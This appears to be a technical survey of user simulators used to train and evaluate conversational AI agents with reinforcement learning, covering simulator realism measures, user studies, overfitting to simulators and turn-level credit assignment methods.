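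Naous, Laban and colleagues then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks for simulated users. It scored 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but report no score with real users on these tasks. UserLM conveyed about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. In 44% of conversations, it also added demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the drop may therefore come from requirements that UserLM left out or made up.

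### Training the simulator by reinforcement

Imitation trains a simulator one message at a time on existing human conversations. Reinforcement learning can train it using scores for how it behaves over a conversation it takes part in. Meta's MIMESIS, which has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, uses imitation first and then reinforcement learning.

The imitation stage uses 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. The data contain what users wrote but no reasoning, so as a side effect the model mostly stops reasoning before it writes. On a test called MISTAKES, the starting model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning and scored 60.7. After imitation, the median fell to 56 words and the score to 25.7, and reinforcement learning alone recovered little of the loss.

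Phan and colleagues therefore added a short training stage with ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The model learns to write this kind of thought privately before writing the user's message. With this stage, the finished 9B simulator wrote a median of 583 words and scored 63.0.

The reinforcement learning stage maximises

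$$J_{\text{sim}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim P_\phi(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R_{\text{sim}}(c,\rho)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the simulator's parameters, $c$ is a task and $\rho$ is what the simulator produces for it, either one reply or a whole conversation. Each task has its own scoring rule $R_{\text{sim}}$. Of the 24 tasks, 23 come from SOUL, a collection that covers conversation, social interaction, cognition, role play and judgement. GPT-5.5 serves as the judge where a task needs one.

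The remaining task rewards awkward behaviour. GPT-5.6 searched the ThoughtTrace conversations for it and sorted the findings into 13 types. By far the most common, with 285 cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Adding requirements after the assistant had made progress came next, with 94, followed by failing to answer a clarifying question, with 78. The simulator then plays a customer who shows one assigned behaviour to a fixed support agent, except in a third of the examples, where it has no such assignment. A judge gives four scores, which combine as

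$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c'}{5}$$

Here $e$ measures whether the behaviour appears, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ whether the messages sound natural, and $c'$ whether the customer sticks to the facts and policies of the scenario. The reward halves if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it. Early in training, the 9B model did this in 41% of its conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but it had mostly stopped after 50 updates.

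Because $c'$ has so little weight, a customer who contradicts their own booking record but scores 1 on everything else still earns 0.9. An agent that trains with such a customer may fail because of the customer's mistake. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can violate a constraint and still earn a high reward. In their tests, the average consistency score hardly changed during training, and the simulator remained cooperative when it had no assigned behaviour.

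The 9B MIMESIS simulator scored 65.7 overall on the SOUL tests, and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9. That lead means little because MIMESIS was trained on the same 23 kinds of task. The simulator's effect on an agent is more informative.

Phan and colleagues froze the simulator and trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with MIMESIS. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine other language models as users. Averaged over those nine, the untrained agent scored about 18.5, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1, and the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored highest with all nine users.

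The gain was uneven across environments. In FunctionGym, the agent trained with MIMESIS as its user averaged 20.5, compared with 6.3 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. It also scored higher in IntentionGym, which neither agent had seen in training. The gain was small on the customer service tasks in τ-bench (15.6 compared with 14.1), where a realistic customer would seem to matter most, and on travel planning (13.8 compared with 13.3).

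The simulator's private thoughts can also help train the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulator's thought and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that sees the note then recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. Training most strongly reinforces the tokens that the note made more likely. The average score rose from 29.5 to 31.1.

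All nine test users were simulators, and they may share habits that people lack. In a separate controlled comparison, people tried assistants trained with different simulators, but nobody has yet tested these agents with people. Claude Opus 5, one of the nine simulators, refused to take part in the persuasion tasks on all 672 recorded turns, and the environment gave every agent a score of zero. An average across simulators can hide this kind of failure. In training, such a refusal would give the policy no learning signal, or would penalize it if other attempts in the same group got an answer.

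### A simulator that rates each reply

MIMESIS produces thoughts but leaves the reward to the task. A simulator from Google Research also produces a score. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, start from the observation that a dissatisfied user often just rephrases the request, so the next message may not reveal what they thought of the last reply. Before each message, their simulator fills in five hidden fields:

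- a first-person thought about the assistant's reply;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- whether the assistant followed the instruction, fully, partly or not at all;
- the type of reaction, which is critique, praise or neutral;
- a summary of any critique or praise in two to five words.

If $z$ stands for these fields, the simulator models $P(z \mid H)\,P(x \mid z, H)$, so the user's message $x$ depends on the evaluation. The instructions limit the thoughts to things a user could notice, such as a wrong format or an ignored part of the request. This makes the ratings more realistic, but errors that users would miss go unpunished.

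Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied these ratings, not the users themselves. It read WildChat conversations, including the user's next message, and wrote about 239,000 sets of fields. It labelled 85% of reactions neutral, 14% critique and 1% praise. The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 base models of three sizes to produce the fields and the message together.

To test the simulators against real judgements, the team used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing that human users had rated as a whole. They averaged each simulator's ratings over the turns of a conversation and compared the result with the human rating. The rank correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40 for the trained simulators, and 0.24, 0.30 and 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The difference was not statistically significant for the largest size. A correlation of 0.4 is useful for comparing large numbers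 of conversations but is little help in judging any single one.

The hidden fields made the simulator slightly worse at critiquing the assistant when real users did. At all three sizes, a simulator trained only to write messages had a higher F1 score, mainly because the one with hidden fields missed more critiques. A simulator that critiques too rarely will put less pressure on a policy to correct its mistakes.

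Naous, Boutilier and colleagues also trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the simulated ratings as its reward. Each training conversation began with a real first message. They tested the assistant on WildBench, a set of 1,024 user requests with checklists, and used Gemini to judge its responses.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 28.8% |
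| Prompted Gemma 3 4B | External judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted Gemma 3 4B | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, messages only | External judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden fields | External judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden fields | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Any choice of simulator and reward gave almost all of the improvement. The trained assistants differ by less than two points, and the reported spread covers repeated sampling from each assistant, not repeated training. The clearer benefit of training on the simulator's own ratings is that it took less than half the computation of using the external judge, because the judge was a larger model that had to read every turn.

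The reward was the average rating over a conversation's turns, which may discourage useful questions. If a clarifying question is rated 3 and the answer that follows is rated 5, the average is 4, the same as for a mediocre answer given immediately. The WildBench test could not reveal this problem because it scored one response per request.

### Measuring likeness to real users

The most common measure is perplexity, which shows how well a simulator predicts messages that real users wrote:

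$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of those messages. A perplexity of 7 means that the simulator is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On conversations from a source outside its training data, the larger UserLM reached 7.4, and an assistant model of the same size reached 36.3. But the simulator always predicts the next message from a real conversation. Perplexity therefore misses the errors that build up once the simulator has to continue from its own earlier messages.

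Phan and colleagues use a set of measures called τ-USI to compare whole conversations on τ-bench. For each feature, such as message length, they compare the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

If real users write 10 words per message and simulated ones write 20, the score is 67. The features fall under four headings. A fifth measure, the calibration of outcomes, is better when lower. The table includes the earlier fine-tuned simulator Osim-8B and, for reference, an agreement score between human annotators.

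| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Osim-8B | MIMESIS-9B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 55.2 | 48.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 87.4 |
| Disclosure of information | 89.8 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification behaviour | 74.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 82.8 | 60.5 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| Calibration error | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.135 | 0.069 | 0.081 |

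*Communication style* includes wordiness and politeness. A simulator can match real users' style and still behave like an assistant. It can also behave like a customer without matching their style, as MIMESIS partly does here. On another benchmark, judges rated GPT-5.5's interaction style closest to that of real users. But a model asked to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right about 99% of the time with GPT-5.5 and about 89% with MIMESIS, so neither comes close to passing for a person.

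*Disclosure* measures how much relevant information users give and how they spread it over the conversation, but not whether the information is correct. Naous, Laban and colleagues measure it by the overlap between the user's words and the summary of the goal, and count lower overlap as better. Real users had an overlap of 1.7% and UserLM 2.7%, but a simulator that never mentioned its goal would get the best possible score, 0%.

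For *clarification behaviour*, the measure compares how often real and simulated users ask for, give or withhold clarification. A simulator can match the overall rates without responding to individual questions as real users do. For example, real customers may refuse an intrusive question and answer a sensible one, while a simulator with the same refusal rate may refuse at random. Training with that simulator would not reward a policy for asking better questions.

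*Reaction to errors* compares, among other things, how often users show dissatisfaction. In one recorded conversation, an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected some missing commas, but it had added none. The learner thanked it. MIMESIS, playing the learner, also accepted the explanation, while three leading assistant models in the same role pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS was closer to the real user, but the policy would learn more from being corrected. Training with a simulator that misses the same errors as users therefore also requires a separate check on correctness.

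All four scores compare averages, so they can miss a lack of variety. If half the simulated users reveal everything at once and the other half reveal nothing, their average can equal that of people who each reveal half. Radmehr and colleagues avoid this by comparing individual records. Density measures how often generated records fall close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real records with a generated one nearby. A simulator that keeps reproducing one typical student has high density and low coverage. When only three real examples of each profile were available, density stayed high but coverage fell.

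*Calibration of outcomes* matters most for training, because it measures whether an agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Tasks go into groups by difficulty, and the error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|s_b - h_b|$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the success rates with simulated and real users. Suppose an agent succeeds with real users on 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and with simulated users on 90% and 30%. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10.

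An agent can have the same success rate with real and simulated users but fail for different reasons. Conversations with real customers may fail because they forget to mention a deadline, and simulated ones because the user refuses to identify themselves. These failures call for different changes in the agent. The figures also describe one fixed agent. Training may lead the policy to produce messages that work on the simulator but not on people. A calibration error measured before training would not reveal this, so a developer has to repeat the comparison with real users and a later version of the policy.

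## Training with simulated users and testing with real ones

To train a policy with a simulated user, a developer repeats four steps:

1. Draw a goal, such as moving a flight to Friday, and give it to the simulator but not to the policy.
2. Let the simulator and the policy converse until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a turn limit.
3. Score the whole transcript. The scorer usually knows the goal, so it can check whether the policy found out what the user wanted.
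4. Run several conversations from the same goal, compare their scores and update the policy. The simulator stays fixed.

A rising score means that the policy is getting better at conversations with this simulator, according to this scorer, but not necessarily at conversations with people. Three research teams tested whether it also improves with people by giving their trained models to real users, and their results differ.

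### Looking ahead from a single reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulated conversations to score individual replies. After each candidate reply, the simulator and the policy continue the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the results:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

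Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a simulated continuation. The result is an estimate of the reply's Q-value, cut off after a few turns. Wu and colleagues ran three continuations per reply, each at most two turns long. The score $R$ has three parts:

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judged interactivity}$$

Task success means closeness to a reference document, working code or a correct maths answer, depending on the task. The middle term penalises text the user has to read or write. For code and maths, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens and doesn't increase after that.

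In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library. The first candidate reply is a finished function that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user had not requested. The second asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the function. Scored on task success alone, both replies got zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring included two simulated future turns, the question scored much higher.

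The trained assistant was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o-mini played the user. In simulated tests, the best version solved 16.5% of 200 maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the untrained model prompted to be proactive. Wu and colleagues present this as a 32% improvement, but it amounts to eight more correct answers. On a set of questions unlike its training tasks, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

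In the user study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each worked with one of three assistants (untrained, prompted to be proactive, or trained) for at least eight turns and rated the interaction every three turns. Wu and colleagues report that training raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using the trained model finished 10.4% faster than those using the untrained one and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Ratings of the untrained model fell in the later turns, while ratings of the other two rose.

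So a model trained with a role-playing simulator can do better with real people, though it is less clear that the simulated conversations were the reason. The first stage of training used conversations in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the assistant's replies, and the 8B model may have improved by imitating them. In simulated tests, rewards based on later turns as well worked better than rewards for the immediate reply alone, but the user study did not include this comparison.

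### An agent that can question its user

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, gave a coding and web-search agent a tool for asking the user questions. To make the questions necessary, they had a language model shorten each software problem from an average of 194 words to 11. GPT-5-nano played the user, with the full description and one of 20 preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as one question at a time or multiple-choice questions only. They reserved eight of these preferences for testing, including questions in Italian and questions without commas.

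The reward adds up task success, the effort demanded of the user and respect for the user's preference. The simulator classifies each question by effort:

- If the full description contains the answer, the effort is low. An agent that asks only such questions gains 0.05.
- If the user has to think and then say "I don't know", the effort is medium and the agent loses 0.1.
- If the user would have to do extra work, such as reading code, the effort is high and the agent loses 0.5.

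In preliminary runs without the small bonus and penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and 51% of them were good. With the bonus and penalties, it asked 1.10 on average, and 93% were good.

Training raised a 36-billion-parameter model's score on the shortened problems from 38.6 to 56.3, about level with GPT-5 at 55.8. The score measures how well the model finds the functions that need changing. The trained agent always asked a question when the problem was vague but seldom did when it was precise. Training on task success alone produced nearly the same task score (56.8), but 42% of sessions were low-effort for the user, compared with 76% with the full reward.

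The agent's task score also stayed between 54.7 and 58.1 when four other language models played the user. But all four were assistants prompted to play the role, so this test can't detect a weakness in the agent that depends on behavior the four have in common.

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience for 300 sessions, covering 100 tasks with each of three agents. The trained agent had an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent fixed 71% of the problems and the untrained one 70%, so the trained agent's higher rating probably came from how it communicated. In 79% of the trained agent's sessions, participants thought it asked about the right number of questions.

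The estimates of effort transferred less well to real users. High-effort questions were very rare in simulation, but with people the trained agent asked more of them than the other agents did. Like the simulator, participants could also see the full problem description and the correct fix, so they had answers that someone who files an 11-word bug report may not have. Some still complained that the agent repeated its questions when they could not supply the details.

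### Changing only the simulator

Neither team trained the same assistant with different kinds of simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this and kept everything else the same. Their assistants all started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and their main simulators from the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. There were four:

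- a role-playing simulator that wrote every message itself, using the prompt from *CollabLLM*;
- the same simulator, but with the first message taken from a real user in the WildChat logs;
- a version of the second that also received one of several personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist;
- a fine-tuned simulator trained on about 269,000 WildChat conversations, which also started from real first messages.

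Conversations lasted at most five turns, as do 91% of those in WildChat. Two AI judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward for GRPO. All attempts in a GRPO group had the same user persona, because otherwise an attempt could have received a negative advantage just for having an impatient user. Each training run needed about 100,000 simulated conversations, and six of its eight processors ran the simulator and the judges.

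The team also trained one assistant without a simulator. This assistant read real WildChat conversations up to a user's message and wrote the next reply, which the same judges scored.

Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, with three AI judges that were not used in training. They also tested two of the assistants with people. In the win rates below, a tie counts as half a win.

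| Training | WildBench checklist items satisfied | Win rate over untrained, WildBench | Win rate over untrained, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Real logs, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | – |

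The 283 participants did the same three kinds of writing as in *CollabLLM*. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one, and continued from it. The 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator over the untrained one was 46.5% to 54.9%, so they showed no clear preference. For the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, the interval was 54.3% to 61.8%. That assistant also beat the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

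The 50.6% result is for the assistant trained with the weakest role-playing simulator. Giving that simulator real first messages and personas closed about half the gap with the fine-tuned simulator on WildBench. An assistant trained with this improved version might also have done better with people, but Suh and colleagues did not include one in the user study.

In the last row of the table, training on real logs was better than training with any role-playing simulator and tied with training with the fine-tuned one, which won 50.7% of their direct comparisons. WildBench favours training on logs because it scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, which is the task the assistant practised. A test with whole conversations would be fairer to the simulator, but participants never tried the assistant trained on logs. A developer who already has logs should try this simpler method first, then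 see how much a simulator adds.

A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the best role-playing simulator with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, neither significantly different from the original 57.7%. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The first two were statistically tied, so most of the gain came from moving to 32 billion parameters. A plausible reason is that a bigger assistant model playing a user writes more fluently but no more like a real user, while a bigger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately.

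### How the gap grows

Each assistant then talked to every simulator, including a new one that no assistant had trained with. Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned the new simulator on later WildChat conversations, in which people mostly talked to newer models. The table gives the training judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100. "RP" stands for role-playing.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with RP | Trained with RP, real first message | Trained with RP and personas | Trained with fine-tuned | Trained on logs |
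|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| RP, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| RP and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Only scores within a row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. In the first row, the assistants trained with the basic role-playing simulator and with the fine-tuned one score almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would conclude that the choice of training simulator made no difference. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the same assistants score 72.9 and 82.5.

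Suh and colleagues explain this as distribution shift: in the test, the assistant meets situations that were rare or absent in training. The trajectory formula from the first section shows why the problem can get worse with every turn. For a given policy and opening message, the policy's terms are the same whether a person or a simulator is on the other side, so they cancel:

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{sim}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{n-1}\frac{u_{\text{real}}(x_{t+1}\mid c, H_t, y_t)}{u_{\text{sim}}(x_{t+1}\mid c, H_t, y_t)}$$

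Suppose a real user is twice as likely as the simulator to write each user message after the first in a particular conversation. A five-turn conversation has four such messages, so it is $2^4 = 16$ times as common in real use as in training. If a real user were ten times as likely to write each one, the factor would be 10,000, and training would almost never include such a conversation.

The scores fit this account. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with the role-playing simulator that used real first messages. When a role-playing simulator played the user, both assistants' scores stayed roughly level as conversations grew longer. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both scores fell, but the role-play-trained assistant's fell faster. Distribution shift may not explain the whole difference, because conversations that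 reach the fifth turn may also involve harder requests or less satisfied users, and the two assistants may not have reached it on the same requests. In the user study, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow over the turns, but the trend is uncertain because there were only about 90 choices per turn.

### Why the user studies disagree

Suh and colleagues took their basic role-playing prompt, their scoring rubric and their writing tasks from *CollabLLM*, but they found no benefit for real users, where Wu and colleagues had found a clear one. Suh and colleagues' assistants were smaller, at 3 billion parameters against 8 billion, and had not been trained to imitate GPT-4o. Their reward also relied entirely on AI judges' opinion of how helpful the assistant had been, whereas Wu and colleagues compared the result with a reference document or a correct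 answer.

The tests also measured different things. Participants in the *CollabLLM* study spent a whole conversation with one assistant and could benefit later from a question it had asked early on. In the newer study, people chose between two next replies, and after each choice both assistants continued from the same history. A useful question therefore helped an assistant's result only if people immediately preferred it to a finished draft, because any later benefit went to both assistants equally. This method may have hidden some of what the role-play-trained assistant had learned, although it still detected the effect of the fine-tuned simulator.

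Sun and colleagues trained agents on a more definite task. The simulated user held a fact that the agent needed, and a program or a known answer determined whether the agent succeeded. An agent can learn to ask for a missing fact from a user who writes nothing like a person, provided the answer is correct. Learning to please someone who is working out what they want from an essay depends much more on how that person reacts. This fits the WildBench results, where the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-playing one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in mathematics or coding.

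I think role-playing simulators are good enough for teaching an agent to ask for facts but poor for teaching it to handle open-ended requests. This is a guess, because none of the three teams compared simulators on a tool-using task with real users.

The newer study has the best design for isolating the effect of the simulator, but its assistants were small, and larger ones may depend less on what they practise. Participants did only writing tasks, all in English. Each assistant was trained only once, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. However, the four simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench when the experiment was repeated with 1.5-billion-parameter assistants, which makes it less likely that the ranking was an accident of one run.

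### A test for overfitting to the simulator

Before training starts, a developer should set aside at least one judge and one simulator for testing. The test simulator has to be of a different kind from the training simulator, not just another assistant model with the same role-playing prompt. A good choice is a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, preferably from other users and a later period. The developer should compare the trained model with the untrained model, the untrained model prompted to ask questions, and a model trained on single replies from real logs.

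After training, the developer runs every assistant with every simulator and reads the scores row by row, as in the table above. One useful number is the share of the improvement that survives a change of simulator:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{gain over the untrained model with the new simulator}}{\text{gain over the untrained model with the training simulator}}$$

When tested with the new fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play keeps $(73.0 - 61.1)/(88.5 - 68.5)$, or about 60%, of its gain. Using real first messages alone leaves that share at 58%, and adding personas raises it to 76%. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator keeps all of its gain.

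An assistant may keep much of its gain with a second simulator and still seem no better to people, as happened with the one that kept 60%. One reason may be that the judges used in training also scored this test. An assistant that has learned what those judges reward will keep scoring well with them, whoever the user is. On WildBench, which used other judges, the same assistant scored only 2.5 points higher than the untrained one on checklist items satisfied. New judges should therefore score the conversations with both simulators, so that the developer can distinguish overfitting to the simulator from overfitting to the judges.

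| Pattern during training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores rise with the training simulator but level off or fall with the new one | The policy is adapting to one simulator's habits |
| Scores rise with both simulators, but only according to the training judges | The policy is learning those judges' tastes |
| Scores hold up in the first turns and fall in later ones, with the new simulator only | The policy has not practised the situations that real conversations lead to |
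| All simulated scores rise, but people see no improvement | The simulators or judges share a fault |

To compare scores by turn number fairly, a developer should use the same goals for every assistant and count conversations that ended early, instead of averaging only those that lasted.

Measuring how closely a simulator resembles real users cannot replace these tests. Suh and colleagues calculated nine such measures for their simulators. Some, including the distribution of message lengths and the ability to predict when a user will stop, ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as the WildBench results of the assistants trained with them, but others, such as average word length and capitalisation, did not.

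The last step is a study with people, which has to be large enough to detect the effect in question. If choices are independent and there are no ties, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so 600 choices give a margin of 4 points and 2,400 give 2. Several choices by the same person are not fully independent, so more are needed for the same margin. Participants in the newer study received $10 each, or $2,830 in total. That is affordable for a final comparison, but such a study is too slow and expensive to run for every checkpoint. At least some participants should spend a whole conversation with one assistant and, where possible, bring their own problems instead of receiving the answers in advance.

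If the tests show overfitting, the developer can start simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and let them run for only a turn or two. This gives the simulator less time to drift from realistic behaviour, but the policy is trained on less of what follows from its questions. The developer can also release the trained assistant to some real users and retrain the simulator on their replies, though this brings back part of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

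## Assigning credit to turns and updating the model

Once a scorer has graded a batch of episodes, the developer has to divide each episode's score among its turns before updating the policy.

### The same credit for every turn

The simplest scheme gives every turn the advantage of the whole episode. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO does this. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times. As for single replies, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. That advantage applies to every action in the attempt. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every turn of the three successes gets +0.58 and every turn of the failure gets −1.73, including any good ones.

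A Q-function would separate the two. In the earlier example of the ambiguous train request, asking which Newport the user means leads to a good ending 95% of the time, and answering at once does so 60% of the time. If the policy asks 20% of the time, the average value of the situation is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. The advantage is therefore +0.28 for asking and −0.07 for answering at once, whatever happens later in a particular episode.

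Episode credit gives the same result on average, but with a lot of noise. In a large group from this policy, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33} \approx 0.47$, so a success gets a credit of about +0.70 and a failure about −1.43. Since 60% of immediate answers end well, training encourages 60% of them, although answering immediately is the worse choice. The average credit for an immediate answer is about −0.15, which has the right sign, but the credits for individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.04, seven times the size of the average.

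Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare failures a large weight. If one attempt out of $G$ fails, each of its turns gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 for four attempts and −3.87 for sixteen. If the judge marked that attempt as a failure by mistake, the update most strongly discourages turns from an attempt that succeeded.

Assigning equal credit to turns doesn't require a second network, but it requires several attempts from the same starting point, and therefore a simulator or an environment that can be reset. To make comparisons within a group fairer, Xue and colleagues have the policy write a short plan before it acts. They sample several plans per task and several attempts per plan, and compare each attempt only with others that followed the same plan, so a well-executed turn loses less credit because of a poor plan. They reward each plan according to its best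 attempts so that poor execution doesn't count against the plan.

### A learned value for each turn

The alternative is to train a critic, a model that estimates how well the episode will end after a given turn. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained a critic on whole messages and used its estimates to train the policy token by token. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The policy runs new episodes and adds them to a store of old ones.
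2. The critic learns two quantities from the store: $Q(s,a)$, the value of sending message $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$, the average value of the messages the current policy would send there.
3. The policy writes new messages for stored situations. Each message receives $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ as its reward, and training proceeds as it would for single replies.

Only the first step requires a user or a tool. The critic learns $Q$ by moving it towards a target:

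$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\longrightarrow\; r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with the turn and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the agent asks which Newport the user means, the user names the Welsh one, and the episode later fails for another reason. The target for the question is the estimated value of the conversation just after the user's answer, perhaps 0.96, so the later failure barely affects it. However, this estimate comes from the critic, and any error in it spreads to earlier turns.

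The main tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify a hidden word and loses a point for every turn until it does. Ordinary PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Much of this hundredfold difference comes from ArCHer reusing old episodes, which PPO discards. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but only on an easier version of the game with ten possible words.

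They give a theoretical reason for valuing whole messages. In the worst case, the error in a token-level critic's advantage estimate is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times that of a message-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6.

Critics become unreliable on messages unlike those in their training data. When Zhou and colleagues used only a fixed set of old games and trained the policy directly to maximise critic scores, it averaged −20, meaning it never found the word. Imitating the best old games gave an average of −15.4. A version of ArCHer that favoured high-value messages but stayed close to those in the data averaged −14.1. ArCHer also has more parts to tune than GRPO, including duplicate critics. It uses the lower of their estimates to limit overrating.

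PPO already has a critic, but the critic usually estimates a value after every token. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found PPO more robust than GRPO on multi-turn tasks, then redefined PPO's steps as turns. They report that this version was effective on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a specified product, and on the puzzle game Sokoban.

Step length matters because PPO commonly blends actual results with the critic's predictions, and an actual result's weight shrinks with every step. With a factor of 0.95 per step, a result 200 tokens later has a weight of about 0.00004, so the update depends almost entirely on the critic. If those tokens make up five turns and each turn is one step, the weight is 0.77. MTPO, from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, also assigns a value to each whole turn, but bases it on the chance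 of winning a comparison.

### Two futures from the same point

A developer with a simulator can avoid a separate critic by continuing a conversation in two ways. REFUEL, the method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Regressing the Relative Future*, takes a situation $s$ from the current policy's own conversations, samples two replies $y$ and $y'$, and runs both to the end. It then fits the new policy by least squares so that

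$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_k(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_k(y'\mid s)}\right]\;\approx\; R - R'$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $R$ and $R'$ are the rewards of the two finished conversations, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The right-hand side is noisy for any one pair, but least squares fits its average, which is the difference between the two Q-values.

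In the Newport example, the average difference between asking and answering is 0.35. With $\eta = 5$, the update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{5 \times 0.35} \approx 5.8$, so a policy that asked 20% of the time would now ask about 59% of the time. The same network serves as the policy and, through the changes in its probabilities, as the estimate of relative value.

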